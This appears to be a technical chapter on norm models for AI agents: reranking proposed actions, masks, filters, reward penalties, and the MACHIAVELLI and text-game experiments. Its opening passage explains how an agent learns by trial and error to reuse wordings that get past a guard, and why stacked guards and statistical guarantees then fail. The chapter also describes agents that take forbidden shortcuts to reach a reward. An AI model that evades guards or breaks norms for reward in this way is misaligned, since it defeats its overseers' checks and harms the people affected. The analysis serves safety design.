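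The main problem is that an agent can learn which attempts get past the guard. If the guard blocks one wording, the agent may try another, and it can reuse any wording that gets through. Suppose each new wording independently has a 10% chance of getting past the guard, and the agent makes 100 attempts. If it uses a new wording every time, about 10 attempts succeed. If it sticks with the first wording that works, about 91 do. An agent that learns by trial and error will tend to do this without any intention to deceive, because only the successful attempts earn a reward.

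Two guards that each catch 90% of violations would together catch 99% if their errors were independent. A second guard helps less than this because norm models often share training data, as Delphi and the RoBERTa classifier do, which makes a violation that one misses more likely to get past the other.

Statistical guarantees have the same problem. Conformal prediction, for example, uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen level, but the guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. An agent that has found a wording that gets past the classifier will keep producing cases unlike the labelled ones.

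## Reranking the actions a language model agent proposes

When a shield blocks an action, the agent or the shield has to find another. With reranking, the agent proposes several actions before it takes any of them, so the norm model can compare alternatives. Each decision has five steps:

1. The agent samples N candidate actions, or N written plans, for the current situation.
2. One model gives each candidate a task score, an estimate of how much it will help with the task.
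3. The norm model gives each candidate a norm score.
4. A rule combines the two scores and selects one candidate.
5. The agent executes that candidate, discards the others and starts again from the new situation.

The agent needs no further training, so the method also works on a commercial model whose parameters the engineer can't change.

A language model doesn't provide Q-values, so the task score must come from another source. *AgentPRM* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which score complete runs, from process reward models, which score single actions or intermediate states. *WebOperator* (2025), an agent for websites, uses a process reward model that turns the instruction into a checklist and scores each proposed action by how much it would help complete the items.

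A separate norm score can be useful even if the language model that proposes the actions also produces the score. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) reports that agents often recognize a dangerous command when asked about it, but overlook the same danger in a concrete run or even issue the command themselves. The paper's remedy is a verifier that critiques each proposed action using a more abstract description of the run.

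### Three rules for combining the scores

The weighted-sum rule subtracts λ times the norm score from each candidate's task score and selects the candidate with the highest result. The filtering rule removes every candidate whose norm score is above the threshold τ and selects the one with the highest task score among the rest. The third rule selects the candidate with the lowest norm score and uses the task score only to break ties.

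The table shows these rules applied to the clinic, using the action values as task scores. "Do nothing" has scores of 0 for both task and norm.

| Rule | Window, key and call proposed | Only window and key proposed | All three and "do nothing" proposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, λ = 3 | Key | Key | Key |
| Weighted sum, λ = 6 | Call | Key | Call |
| Filter, τ = 0.5 | Key | Key | Key |
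| Filter, τ = 0.3 | Call | No candidate left | Call |
| Norm score first | Call | Key | Do nothing |

As with a reward penalty, the right λ for a weighted sum depends on the scale of the task scores, and the scale of a language model's ratings may vary between situations. If the model rates the candidates between 2 and 9 in one situation and between 7 and 8 in another, the same λ gives the norm score far more influence in the second. Filtering avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the task scores, but it treats norm scores of 0.02 and 0.29 alike when τ is 0.3.

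Ranking actions by norm score first makes the agent do nothing whenever it can, which is also the drawback of ethical embedding with learned scores. If all norm scores up to 0.1 counted as equal, the agent would choose the call because it has the higher task score.

Of the three, only filtering can reject every candidate. If that happens, *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), a method for steering agents with a learned world model, lets the agent sample further batches. If no candidate in those passes, the agent executes one from its initial proposal so that it never stalls. In the clinic example, that would be the window or the key. *LCO* stops the agent instead of letting it execute a rejected candidate.

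*Safety Game* (2025) keeps a safe fallback among the candidates and maximizes helpfulness under a safety limit measured against that fallback. It may choose at random between candidates, like the clinic agent that used up its budget by taking the key 43% of the time. It deals with written answers, where the fallback can be a refusal, but an agent needs a fallback action that is safe in the current situation.

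### Multiplying the scores in SayCan

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, combined two scores by multiplication. Their system, SayCan, controls a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, such as "find a sponge". For each skill it calculates

P(skill is a useful next step | instruction) × P(skill succeeds | state)

The first probability comes from PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. The second comes from a value function trained with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so a skill's value is its chance of success. The robot executes the skill with the highest product of the two, adds it to the prompt and repeats until "done" scores highest.

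The second score keeps the robot from attempting things it can't do. In a mock kitchen with 101 instructions, human raters approved 84% of SayCan's plans, compared with 67% when actions were chosen by the language model's preference alone. The gain was largest on 11 instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, where approval rose from 18% to 64%. The robot carried out 74% of the 101 instructions successfully.

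SayCan's second score measures feasibility, but an engineer could replace it with 1 minus the norm score. At the clinic, multiplying this factor by the original softmax probabilities would give about 0.03 for the window, 0.15 for the key and 0.04 for the call, so the agent would take the key. On a logarithmic scale, the product is a weighted sum in which the norm term has a fixed weight, which is too small here. Raising the norm factor to the fourth power would be enough to select the call.

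A norm factor could also make SayCan stop too early more often. In the longest tasks, most failures came from the language model choosing "done" too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. Stopping usually has a low norm score, so the extra factor would favour it even more.

### Options the agent never proposes

SayCan scores every skill on its list, but when an agent writes its own commands, reranking can choose only among the commands the agent sampled, so it can't select a permitted option that the agent never proposed. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) makes the same point: "Candidate filtering can only improve the actions it receives."

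If each sample contains the permitted option with probability p, and the samples are independent, N samples contain it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| Chance per sample | 4 samples | 8 samples | 16 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |

To have a 95% chance of sampling an action at least once, the agent would need 29 samples if the action's probability is 0.1 and 299 if it is 0.01. The clinic agent originally calls the owner less than 5% of the time, so eight samples from its softmax include the call only about 32% of the time. In the other 68% of cases, it commits a violation even if the norm model is perfect and its score takes priority. On a longer route, if four steps in a row each depend on an option that the pool contains 81% of the time, all four are available only 44% of the time.

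The model that chooses among the candidates must also be able to recognize the right one. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on computer tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The agent, the 9-billion-parameter model TMAX-9B, solved 50.0% of the tasks without reranking. With eight candidates per step, it solved 68.0% when the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol chose among them, but only 51.0% when TMAX-9B chose. The small model had been proposing better commands but couldn't reliably identify them. A weak norm model could similarly fail to select permitted actions that the agent had proposed.

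A similar gap appears when researchers select among complete attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the chance of at least one attempt succeeding rises with the number of attempts, but is only an upper limit on what selection can achieve. In *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), even the best selection method tried fell noticeably short of this limit.

### Near-duplicates and varied candidates

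An average p can hide large differences between situations. Suppose an agent proposes calling the owner in every sample in one situation out of ten, and never in the other nine. Its average p is 0.1, but drawing 16 samples still produces the call in only 10% of situations. The samples without the call may be near-duplicates, such as "break the window", "smash the glass" and "throw a stone through the window". These fill three places in the pool with one act and give the norm model three chances to misjudge it.

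The simplest way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Near zero, the agent gives almost the same answer every time, as *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) notes for robots. In the clinic, the chance that eight samples include the call is 3% at a temperature of 0.5, 32% at 1 and 70% at 2. But a high temperature also makes nonsensical commands more likely.

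Changing what the agent conditions on can work better than resampling. *PlanDiv* (2026) has a robot policy generate each candidate from a different internal plan. The comparison method uses the same random numbers but draws all its candidates from one plan. On one set of simulated tasks, eight candidates from different plans removed 30% of the failures that occurred with a single candidate. On another, four candidates removed 40%. Resampling the same plan removed 17% to 21%. Other systems rephrase the instruction or, as in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025), sample from several agents.

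These methods aim at task success, and candidates that differ in technique may all break the same norm. An engineer could instead ask the agent for at least one candidate that starts by getting permission, rather than rely on chance to produce one.

The tools available to the agent also limit which actions it can propose. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) ranks the tools in a library by relevance and risk, then gives the agent a short list. This reduced the number of risky tools on the list, while the quality of the retrieved tools stayed competitive. Like a mask, this method can block permitted actions, because the agent can't propose an action if the system has wrongly removed the tool for it.

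### The cost of each decision

Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, measured how much reranking increased output tokens on 89 computer tasks. One language model proposed the commands, and a stronger one picked the command most likely to make progress. With four candidates per turn, an attempt used 3.6 to 5.7 times as many output tokens as without reranking, depending on the models, and with eight it used 5.6 to 8.7 times as many.

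The number of tokens used per decision rose even more than the total, because the attempts became shorter. In one pairing with eight candidates, total tokens rose 5.6-fold while the average attempt fell from 69.5 turns to 33.9, so each turn used between 11 and 12 times as many tokens. A separate norm model would add more computation.

The way the selector compares candidates also affects the cost. Kang and colleagues tried three ways with TMAX-9B as its own selector and eight candidates per step:

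| Method | Selector calls per step | Selector output per run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose from the full list | 1 | 600 tokens |
| Score each candidate separately | 8 | 7,000 tokens |
| Compare every pair | 28 | 125,700 tokens |

Comparing pairs worked best, solving 54.8% of tasks. Training the selector on GPT-5.6 Sol's comparisons raised this to 57.1%, still far below the 68.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol itself as the selector.

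Pairwise comparisons are less suitable for norms, because they show which candidate is better but not whether any is acceptable. A comparison between breaking a window and taking a key will favor taking the key, even if neither is acceptable. Rejecting candidates below a threshold requires a separate score for each one. An engineer can still use comparisons for the task score, and filtering with the norm model first leaves fewer pairs to compare. If the norm model removes three of eight candidates, the number of pairs falls from 28 to 10.

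*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) saves computation by using extra computation for selection only when the sampled actions disagree. Applying this rule to norm checks is risky, because the check would be skipped when all eight sampled actions are to break the window, which is when the agent most needs it.

### Reranking steps or full plans

An agent can also rerank full plans, which lets the norm model catch violations that no single step reveals, such as borrowing a key under a pretence. But a full plan has to be right at every step, so acceptable plans are rarer than acceptable steps. Suppose a task involves three decisions, and at each one the agent proposes a permitted option half the time. Then one plan in eight is free of violations, and a sample of eight plans includes at least one such plan 66% of the time. If the agent instead samples eight candidates at each step,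 it has a permitted option at all three steps about 99% of the time.

Step-by-step reranking has the same weakness as a mask, since an agent can choose the best candidate at each step and still reach a dead end. Planning lets the agent look further ahead, but the plan may rest on a wrong guess, for example that the owner will answer the phone. The agent has to replan when it learns otherwise.

*R-WoM* (2025), which is designed for agents that operate computers, uses a world model to simulate the next few steps after each candidate action and a reward function to score the simulated results. A norm model could score the same simulations. *AgentRM* (2025) describes beam search, which maintains several partial runs, extends each with several actions and keeps the states with the highest scores. Beam search requires either a simulator or a way to return the real environment to earlier states.

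Some systems select among completed runs. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) rewrites each run as a narrative of what the agent did and has a judge compare the narratives, a format that would also suit a norm model. This works on a benchmark, where every run can have its own copy of the environment, but Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent on a user's computer has no such copies. At the clinic, if the agent made eight real attempts and the judge chose the best, any windows broken in the other seven would stay broken.

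### Experiments with agents

Most experiments select candidate actions only for progress on the task. These include the two studies of computer tasks and *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which tested selection at each step on TauBench, a simulation of customer service. Two experiments include a safety or norm score. *LCO* used ToolEmu, an environment with simulated tools, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) used games from MACHIAVELLI. The arrows in the table run from the agent's result without reranking to its result with reranking.

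| Experiment | Selected for | Candidates | Task result | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol selecting | Progress | 8 | 50.0% → 68.0% solved | Not measured |
| Bhandari and colleagues, Qwen3.6 proposing | Progress | 8 | 47.5% → 55.2% solved | Risky actions in 10% → 3% of runs |
| *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, TauBench | Progress | 9 | 48.7% → 55.7% solved | Not reported |
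| *LCO* | Usefulness and safety | 3 | Helpfulness 6.71 → 6.52 | 18.8% → 4.4% |
| Overman and Bayati, β = 0.10 | Utility minus a penalty | About 5 | Game reward 54.0 → 49.0 | 21.5% → 10.9% |

The fall in risky actions in the second row is weak evidence that selecting for progress also makes an agent safer. A language model judged the runs, which covered 36 tasks, and the fall was not statistically significant. When the other model proposed the actions, the share rose from 3% to 4%. Risky commands probably rarely help with these tasks, whereas breaking the clinic's window is the fastest way to the reward.

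#### Selecting for safety with simulated tools

*LCO* also varied the number of candidates. GPT-4o ranked them for safety and usefulness, and GPT-4 judged how often the agent behaved unsafely.

| Initial candidates | Unsafe behaviour | Helpfulness | Tokens per task | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 18.84% | 6.71 | 1,030 | 2.56 s |
| 1 | 8.57% | 6.36 | 2,010 | 4.50 s |
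| 3 | 4.35% | 6.52 | 4,890 | 9.30 s |
| 5 | 4.29% | 6.73 | 6,830 | 12.50 s |

About 70% of the total reduction occurred with a single initial candidate. It probably came from the safety rules that the agent writes for itself beforehand and the option to stop, rather than from choosing between alternatives. Increasing the number of candidates from one to three halved the remaining rate, and a further increase to five changed almost nothing.

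In a separate test, a GPT-3.5 agent using only sampling and selection, without the self-written rules, had an unsafe rate of 6.25%. The rate with the rules alone was 7.09%, so each part seems to help by itself. These figures call for caution because the paper gives two different rates for the complete system with GPT-3.5, 6.99% and 2.08%, and two for GPT-4, 6.99% and 0.69%.

#### A weighted sum that adjusts itself

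In the MACHIAVELLI games, each situation comes with about five options, so the agent can't fail to propose one. Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate each option's usefulness U from 0 to 10. Five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

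where qᵢ is the rating from overseer i and a₀ is the option with the fewest detected violations. The absolute value has an odd effect, because an option that the overseers rate as more honest or kinder than a₀ also receives a penalty.

After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − β), where ℓ counts the avoidable violations in the chosen action and β is the target rate. This is the same update as in the Lagrangian method, but it is made while the agent is in use. A large enough λ always makes the agent choose a₀, and Overman and Bayati use this to prove that the average violation rate approaches β or less. The guarantee takes time to become useful. In the experiment, λ starts at 0 and η = 0.1. With those settings, if λ had to reach 0.8 before the agent always chose a₀, the guaranteed limit on the average rate would still be 9 percentage points above β after 100 steps.

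In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the results over ten runs of 100 steps were much closer to the targets than that:

| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always a₀ | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| β = 0.05 | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| β = 0.10 | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| β = 0.15 | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At β = 0.15, violations fell by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward. Stricter targets reduced reward more, although rewards varied so much between runs that small differences mean little.

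Claude Sonnet 4.5 also detects the violations used to calculate the reported rates. Its counts determine a₀, the updates to λ and the loss the method controls, so always choosing a₀ gives a 0% rate by definition. If the detector missed a theft, λ would not rise in response. The method also needs this feedback after every step. A detector can easily supply it in a game, but it is much harder to get at a real clinic, where it may take days for anyone to notice that a key is missing.

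## Norm models used in training compared with norm models used only at decision time

Reranking works on an agent that has finished training. It leaves the agent's weights unchanged, so the norm model has to run every time the agent acts. A reward penalty changes what the agent learns, so the agent can act without the norm model after training. An engineer can apply a deduction from action values during training, during use or both.

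One agent at the clinic learned with a reward penalty of λ = 6. A second learned from the task reward alone, and a filter with τ = 0.3 blocks the window and the key at each decision. While the filter is running, the second agent always calls the owner, whereas the first still takes the key about 39% of the time. If the norm model is then removed from both, the first agent behaves as before, breaking the window only about 4% of the time. The second goes back to breaking it about 70% of the time, because the filter never changed its action values.

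An agent can lose its trained restraint if it keeps learning from the task reward alone. The first agent will soon take the key, receive no penalty and raise its estimate for the key to 9. From then on it will take the key about 85% of the time. An agent trained behind a mask never learns to avoid the masked actions, so it has no such restraint to lose.

Language models may have a similar problem. *The Straight and Narrow* (2026) argues that current alignment methods often act as superficial guardrails that barely affect how a model represents morality internally. Its method works at decision time but inside the network. The system uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to detect when to intervene, and then adds a "moral vector" to that activity. The weights stay the same, so the effect disappears if an engineer switches the system off.

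### Changing, running and checking the norm model

Suppose the neighbours agree that anyone may use their keys in an emergency. With a filter, an engineer can replace the norm model, and the agent's next choice will reflect the change. The replacement may require new labelled examples and a new classifier. By contrast, every agent with the old norm in its weights needs more training.

A filter delays every action, while a trained agent acts as fast as it would have without the norm model. Which approach needs more computation depends on how long the agent is in use. If an agent trains for 50,000 steps with five options at each, scoring every option takes 250,000 evaluations. A filter reaches the same number after 50,000 decisions and adds more with each further decision. Training therefore needs less computation for an agent that makes many decisions under stable norms.

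A filter applied at decision time is easier to audit than an agent trained with the norm model. The filter can record the agent's original probabilities, the norm scores and the final choice, so a reviewer can tell whether a violation happened because the norm model missed it or because the filter was too weak. The reviewer can also recalculate a recorded choice with a different threshold. The trained agent's action values combine task reward and penalties, and separating them usually requires training a second agent without the norm model. Neither approach shows why the norm model gave a particular score.

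### Steering trained agents in the MACHIAVELLI games

*Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, published in November 2025 and presented at AAAI 2026) directly compares the two approaches on the MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his water and supplies and leave him alive. Labels record the points and achievements each option earns, as well as ethical violations, power-seeking and harm to other characters' well-being.

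The benchmark reserves 30 games for testing. To save training time, Mujtaba and colleagues excluded two with more than 2,000 scenes, then picked the ten with the best coverage of the violations they were studying: *Battlemage*, *Slammed*, *I-Cyborg*, *Undercover Agent*, *Avatar of the Wolf*, *Trials of the Thief-Taker*, *Metahuman Inc.*, *A Midsummer Night's Choice*, *Werewolves: Haven Rising* and *Mysteries of Baroque*. They trained a separate Q-learning agent on each game for 50,000 steps, which took several hours per game.

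For comparison, they trained a second set of agents with Pan and colleagues' "artificial conscience", a language model that predicts immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking. It lowers an action's value when a prediction exceeds a threshold. The paper describes this deduction as biasing the values during training, but doesn't state whether it also applied during testing. If it did, these agents used a norm model at both stages.

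#### The classifiers

The decision-time method uses a separate classifier for each kind of violation. Mujtaba and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, ModernBERT, on scenes and options from the benchmark's training games, so the classifiers had never processed text from the ten test games. Accuracy averaged 88.8% and recall 89.6%, but these averages don't show the high rate of false alarms. The last column here is calculated from the reported recall and F1, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct.

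| Violation | Accuracy | Recall | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical harm | 95.1% | 96.3% | 45% |
| Deception | 90.6% | 85.3% | 29% |
| Killing | 92.5% | 94.2% | 11% |
| Stealing | 91.6% | 97.6% | 6% |
| Unfairness | 67.0% | 66.7% | 1% |

Killing is so rare in the data that a classifier that never flagged it would be about 99% accurate. The researchers accepted more false alarms in return for fewer misses. They also trained each classifier on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, which tends to raise its scores for all options. This would be a serious problem for a mask with a fixed threshold, but it matters less here because the method compares the options within a scene, and an equal rise in every logit cancels out.

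#### Mixing two policies

The method mixes the trained agent's probabilities with the classifier's:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_task(a) + α P_norm(a)

Here α is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. P_task is the softmax of the agent's Q-values. P_norm is the softmax of the classifier's logits with their signs reversed, so the option least likely to be a violation has the highest probability. If the logit corresponds to a norm score n, P_norm is proportional to (1 − n)/n, the odds that the option is acceptable. In the clinic, this gives:

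| First step | P_task | P_norm | Mixed, α = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the window | 70% | 0.3% | 35% |
| Take a neighbour's key without asking | 26% | 7% | 16% |
| Call the owner | 5% | 92% | 49% |

Breaking the window keeps half its original probability, however confident the classifier is. Mixing the policies is equivalent to using the classifier's choice with probability α at each step. To reduce the chance of breaking the window to 5%, α would have to be about 0.93. Subtracting a large penalty from the action's value would achieve this with much less effect on the agent's other choices.

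The coin toss also disrupts long plans. Even at α = 0.2, the chance that the task policy makes ten decisions in a row is 11%. The classifier also influences choices in scenes with no moral stakes. If two harmless options have norm scores of 0.01 and 0.001, P_norm gives the second a probability of 91%, although the difference is probably meaningless.

#### Two readings of the results

Points are a percentage of those available in each game. Violations are scored relative to an agent that picks options at random, which scores 100.

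| Agent | Points | Total violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base agent | 29.67 | 162.05 |
| Shaped in training | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| Steered, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 |
| Steered, α = 1 | 11.9 | 94.7 |
| Random play | 11.98 | 100 |
| Oracle | 13.1 | 82.3 |

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than shaping during training does. Total violations are lower, and power-seeking falls to 96.4 at α = 0.5, compared with 106.3 for the agent shaped in training. For each of the ten kinds of violation, the agent steered away from that kind at α = 0.5 scores lower on it than the agent shaped in training. On deception, for example, the scores are 79 and 98.

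The same table can support the opposite conclusion, because shaping in training was clearly better in these games for anyone who needs the agent to complete its task. Shaping in training removed 56 of the base agent's 162 violation points and kept 93% of its game points. Steering at α = 0.5 removed 62 violation points but kept only 53% of the game points. Random play already earns about 12 points, so the steered agent kept only about a fifth of what the base agent had gained by learning. At α = 1, it kept none of that gain. At α = 0.2, steering gave 106.0 violation points, nearly the same as shaping in training, but the agent earned only 19.2 game points instead of 27.65.

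At α = 0.2, most of the steered agents' reduction in total violations relative to the base agent can't come from the classifiers' moral judgements. In another experiment, the researchers reversed the sign to steer the base agent *towards* each violation. Total violations at this setting still fell from 162.05 to 107.8, almost as far as when the classifiers discouraged violations, and all ten agents scored lower than the base agent on the violation they were steered towards.

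A likely reason is that any interference disrupts the routes that earn both points and violations. Another possibility is a difference in randomness. The steered agents sample actions from a softmax, and the paper doesn't state whether the base agent did the same or always took the highest-value action. Mixing the base agent's policy with a classifier that scored all options equally would have been a useful control.

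The classifiers had some effect of their own, particularly at higher weights. At α = 0.6, the deception score was 78 when the agent was steered away from deception and 137 when it was steered toward deception. The same technique can undo restraint learned in training. At α = 0.8, reversed steering raised the killing score of the agent shaped in training from 102 to 163.

#### One violation at a time

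Each steered agent avoided only one kind of violation or power-seeking. The totals in the table are averages over these agents, and no single agent achieved the low scores on all ten violations. The agent shaped in training had to deal with immorality, harm to well-being and power-seeking at once. This difference favours the steered agents in comparisons of individual violations but disadvantages them in the totals, because each ignored most of what the totals count.

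Steering an agent away from one violation can lead it to commit another. In the scene with the wounded man, an agent that avoids only killing would still take his water. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm were negatively correlated with deception and spying, probably because the games often offer a lie as the milder alternative to violence.

Combining the classifiers reduces the influence of each one, because the formula averages their probabilities. With two classifiers and α = 0.5, each has a weight of 0.25. Agents that used the deception classifier and a classifier for one kind of harm had deception scores of 88 and 90, compared with 79 for the agent that used the deception classifier alone. This is about what one would expect from a weight of 0.25, since the deception classifier alone gave a score of 92 at α = 0.2 and 84 at α = 0.4. With all ten classifiers, each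 would have a weight of 0.05. Combining the norm scores before converting them into probabilities might avoid this problem.

The comparison is also limited because the two approaches used different norm models and because the researchers tried several values of α but only one setting of the artificial conscience. Their significance tests compare the steered agents with the base agent, not with the agent shaped in training. The appendix also reports physical-harm scores of 104 at α = 0.5 and 91 at α = 1, where the main results report 85 and 62.

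Even the oracle didn't avoid every violation. It scored between 16 and 44 on the violation it was avoiding, which can happen because some scenes offer only bad options. A reward penalty during training can teach an agent to stay away from such scenes, but steering only at decision time can't.

### MorAL: a moral policy that learns during training

*Stay Moral and Explore* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) combined the two stages in an agent called MorAL (Moral Awareness Adaptive Learning). *Towards Capable and Ethical Text-based Game Agents* (Shi, 2025) describes it in more detail. MorAL is built on CALM, but the GPT-2 model that proposes its 40 commands keeps learning during play and also serves as a moral policy.

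Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent plays and updates its action values. It also stores up to 50 of its best runs, preferring high scores, then short runs, then recent ones. In the second phase, which takes place every 2,000 steps, the GPT-2 model learns to imitate these runs. The loss for a command a in context c is

L(c, a) = −k × (1 − P(immoral)) × log P(a | c)

where P(immoral) comes from the same RoBERTa classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues used, and k is a scale factor that shrinks over time. The weighting resembles GALAD's, but the examples come from the agent's own successful runs in the current game instead of transcripts of other games.

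When the agent chooses a command, it mixes the two policies with the same formula as in the MACHIAVELLI experiment, but the moral policy replaces the classifier and its weight α is only 0.14. The moral policy adds little delay, because the GPT-2 model already has to run to propose the commands. Unlike a pure norm score, it gives a high probability only to commands that resemble what the agent did in runs that earned points. Once an episode lasts longer than any of the agent's stored runs, the agent stops using the moral policy so that it continues to explore in the later, less familiar part of the episode.

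Shi and colleagues tested MorAL on 15 of the Jiminy Cricket games, with five starting points per game. The last two rows come from versions of MorAL without some of its parts.

| Agent | Immorality | Percent Completion | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CALM | 3.35 | 4.96 | 0.68 |
| CALM with reward penalty | 2.56 | 4.92 | 0.52 |
| CALM with policy shaping | 2.23 | 4.90 | 0.45 |
| MorAL | 2.11 | 5.83 | 0.36 |
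| MorAL without mixing at choice | 2.81 | 6.78 | 0.41 |
| MorAL without mixing or moral weighting | 3.62 | 7.16 | 0.51 |

MorAL got 19% further than the agent with policy shaping, and its Immorality was 5% lower. By game, MorAL's Immorality was lower in nine and higher in six, including *Zork III*, where it scored 1.48 and the policy-shaping agent scored 0.65.

The last two rows help separate the effects of the two stages. The agent that imitated its own best runs got much further than CALM but behaved slightly more immorally. Adding the moral weighting in training then reduced Immorality by 22% and completion by 5%. Mixing in the moral policy at decision time reduced Immorality by another 25% and completion by 14%. The training stage therefore reduced completion less for a similar drop in Immorality, which agrees with the MACHIAVELLI results. The comparison doesn't fully separate the stages,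 because Shi added the parts in only one order and didn't test mixing without the moral weighting. The mixed-in policy was also a product of training.

MorAL still commits violations that the game requires. In *Hollywood Hijinx*, the agent has to break into a kitchen and take everything to progress. On a later visit, CALM tries to take everything again, while MorAL leaves.

A moral policy learned in training is harder to change than a decision-time filter, but a later method reduces the human work involved. In *Human-Guided Moral Decision Making in Text-Based Games*, Shi, Fang and colleagues have people judge morally relevant scenes from the agent's stored runs. These judgements update both the model that proposes commands and the norm model. The method can adapt to one person's values with a little feedback, but the agent still has to learn from that feedback before its behaviour changes.

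### Using both stages together

Mujtaba and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the agents that already had the artificial conscience. The table compares the results with those for the base agents. The α = 0 row shows results for the unsteered agents.

| α | Base agent: points | Base agent: violations | Shaped in training: points | Shaped in training: violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
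| 0 | 29.67 | 162.05 | 27.65 | 105.70 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 18.3 | 104.0 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 101.8 | 16.3 | 103.0 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99.0 | 14.8 | 99.5 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 13.3 | 96.4 |

With steering on, the two kinds of agent are almost indistinguishable. For the agent shaped in training, steering at α = 0.2 reduced violations by less than 2 points but lowered its game score of 27.65 by more than 9 points. This removed most of what the agent had gained by learning to earn points with fewer violations.

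MorAL's mixture reduced the agent's progress much less. Its mixing weight was lower, and its moral policy was trained on successful runs, so the actions it favoured were more likely to be useful. The attribute classifiers have no information about which options lead to points. A filter that intervenes only above a threshold might also combine better with a trained agent, because it wouldn't change the agent's choices in most harmless scenes, but the MACHIAVELLI experiment didn't include one. Li and colleagues suggest combining their constrained training with a language model that already proposes more ethical commands.

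Training can also make a later filter more reliable, because it leaves fewer violations for the filter to catch. The benefit is smaller if both stages use the same norm model. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, neither stage flags taking the neighbour's key, so the agent learns to take it and the filter allows it.

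## How penalties and masks change exploration

An agent learns what an action leads to by trying it, so a norm model used during training also affects what the agent can learn. Suppose the clinic agent starts with all its estimates at zero, samples from a softmax and learns from each step only once. Its reward penalty has a weight of λ = 6, which is enough to make calling the owner the best option in the end.

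The first time the agent breaks the window, it earns 10 and loses 5.7, so its estimate for breaking the window rises to 4.3. The other estimates are still zero, so it then breaks the window about 97% of the time. It has to complete the owner's route four times before the call reaches its full value, but it starts that route only about once in 100 attempts, so on average it breaks the window several hundred times before then.

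The agent will avoid the window after a single try only if the penalty exceeds the whole reward, which requires λ to be above 10 / 0.95 ≈ 10.5.

With a mask at τ = 0.3, the agent calls the owner from its first attempt and learns the call's full value in four passes, without any violations. A deduction of 10 has nearly the same effect, because the agent would at first choose the window only about once in 22,000 attempts.

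| Method | When the norm model first affects the agent | What the agent learns about flagged actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward penalty | After it has taken a flagged action | Where they lead, with the penalty included |
| Budget with an adjustable λ | After it has gone over budget | Where they lead, at first with little or no penalty |
| Deduction from action values | At its first choice | Very little, unless the norm model flags every option |
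| Action mask | At its first choice | Nothing |
| Norm-aware generation | At its first list of candidates | Only where the remaining ones lead |
| Shield with a safety critic | Once the critic has learned from some violations | Often the result of the replacement action |
| Filter or reranking added after training | After training | Where they lead, with no penalty |

*MC-CPO* (2026) illustrates the last row with a simulated tutor. Without constraints, the tutor learned to exploit its reward almost every time and broke the teaching constraints in nearly every episode. Adding a filter only at evaluation did not change its behaviour during training. With constrained training, violations fell to nearly zero after an initial period, and the return settled at 0.60, about what the researchers expected a safe policy to earn, instead of 0.999.

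### How one blocked step cuts off a reward

A mask prevents violations by stopping the agent from trying the masked actions, which is a problem when the norm model is wrong. In the earlier example of the owner's route, the norm model wrongly gives a score of 0.60 to the agent letting itself in with the door code. For simplicity, suppose this is the only route and the agent can give up at any point for a reward of 0.

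| Step | Correct value | Mask, τ = 0.5 | Penalty of 6, after one visit | Penalty of 6, after many visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Call the owner | 7.29 | 0 | 0 | 2.43 |
| Walk to the door | 8.10 | 0 | 0 | 2.70 |
| Let itself in with the code | 9 | Never tried | −6 | 3 |
| Deliver the medicine | 10 | Never tried | 10 | 10 |

If a mask blocks the agent from entering a building, the agent never receives a reward that could test whether entry should be forbidden. It also can't find anything else inside, such as medicine for a second patient.

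Letting the agent in would produce some evidence about the false alarm, but a mask blocks the step, so no such evidence is recorded. A norm model that scores outcomes could include the owner's thanks in its score, and an engineer could notice that a flagged step leads to a lot of reward and ask someone to check it. Entry alone wouldn't expose the false alarm, because the reward is the same whether the owner gave the agent the code or the agent stole it.

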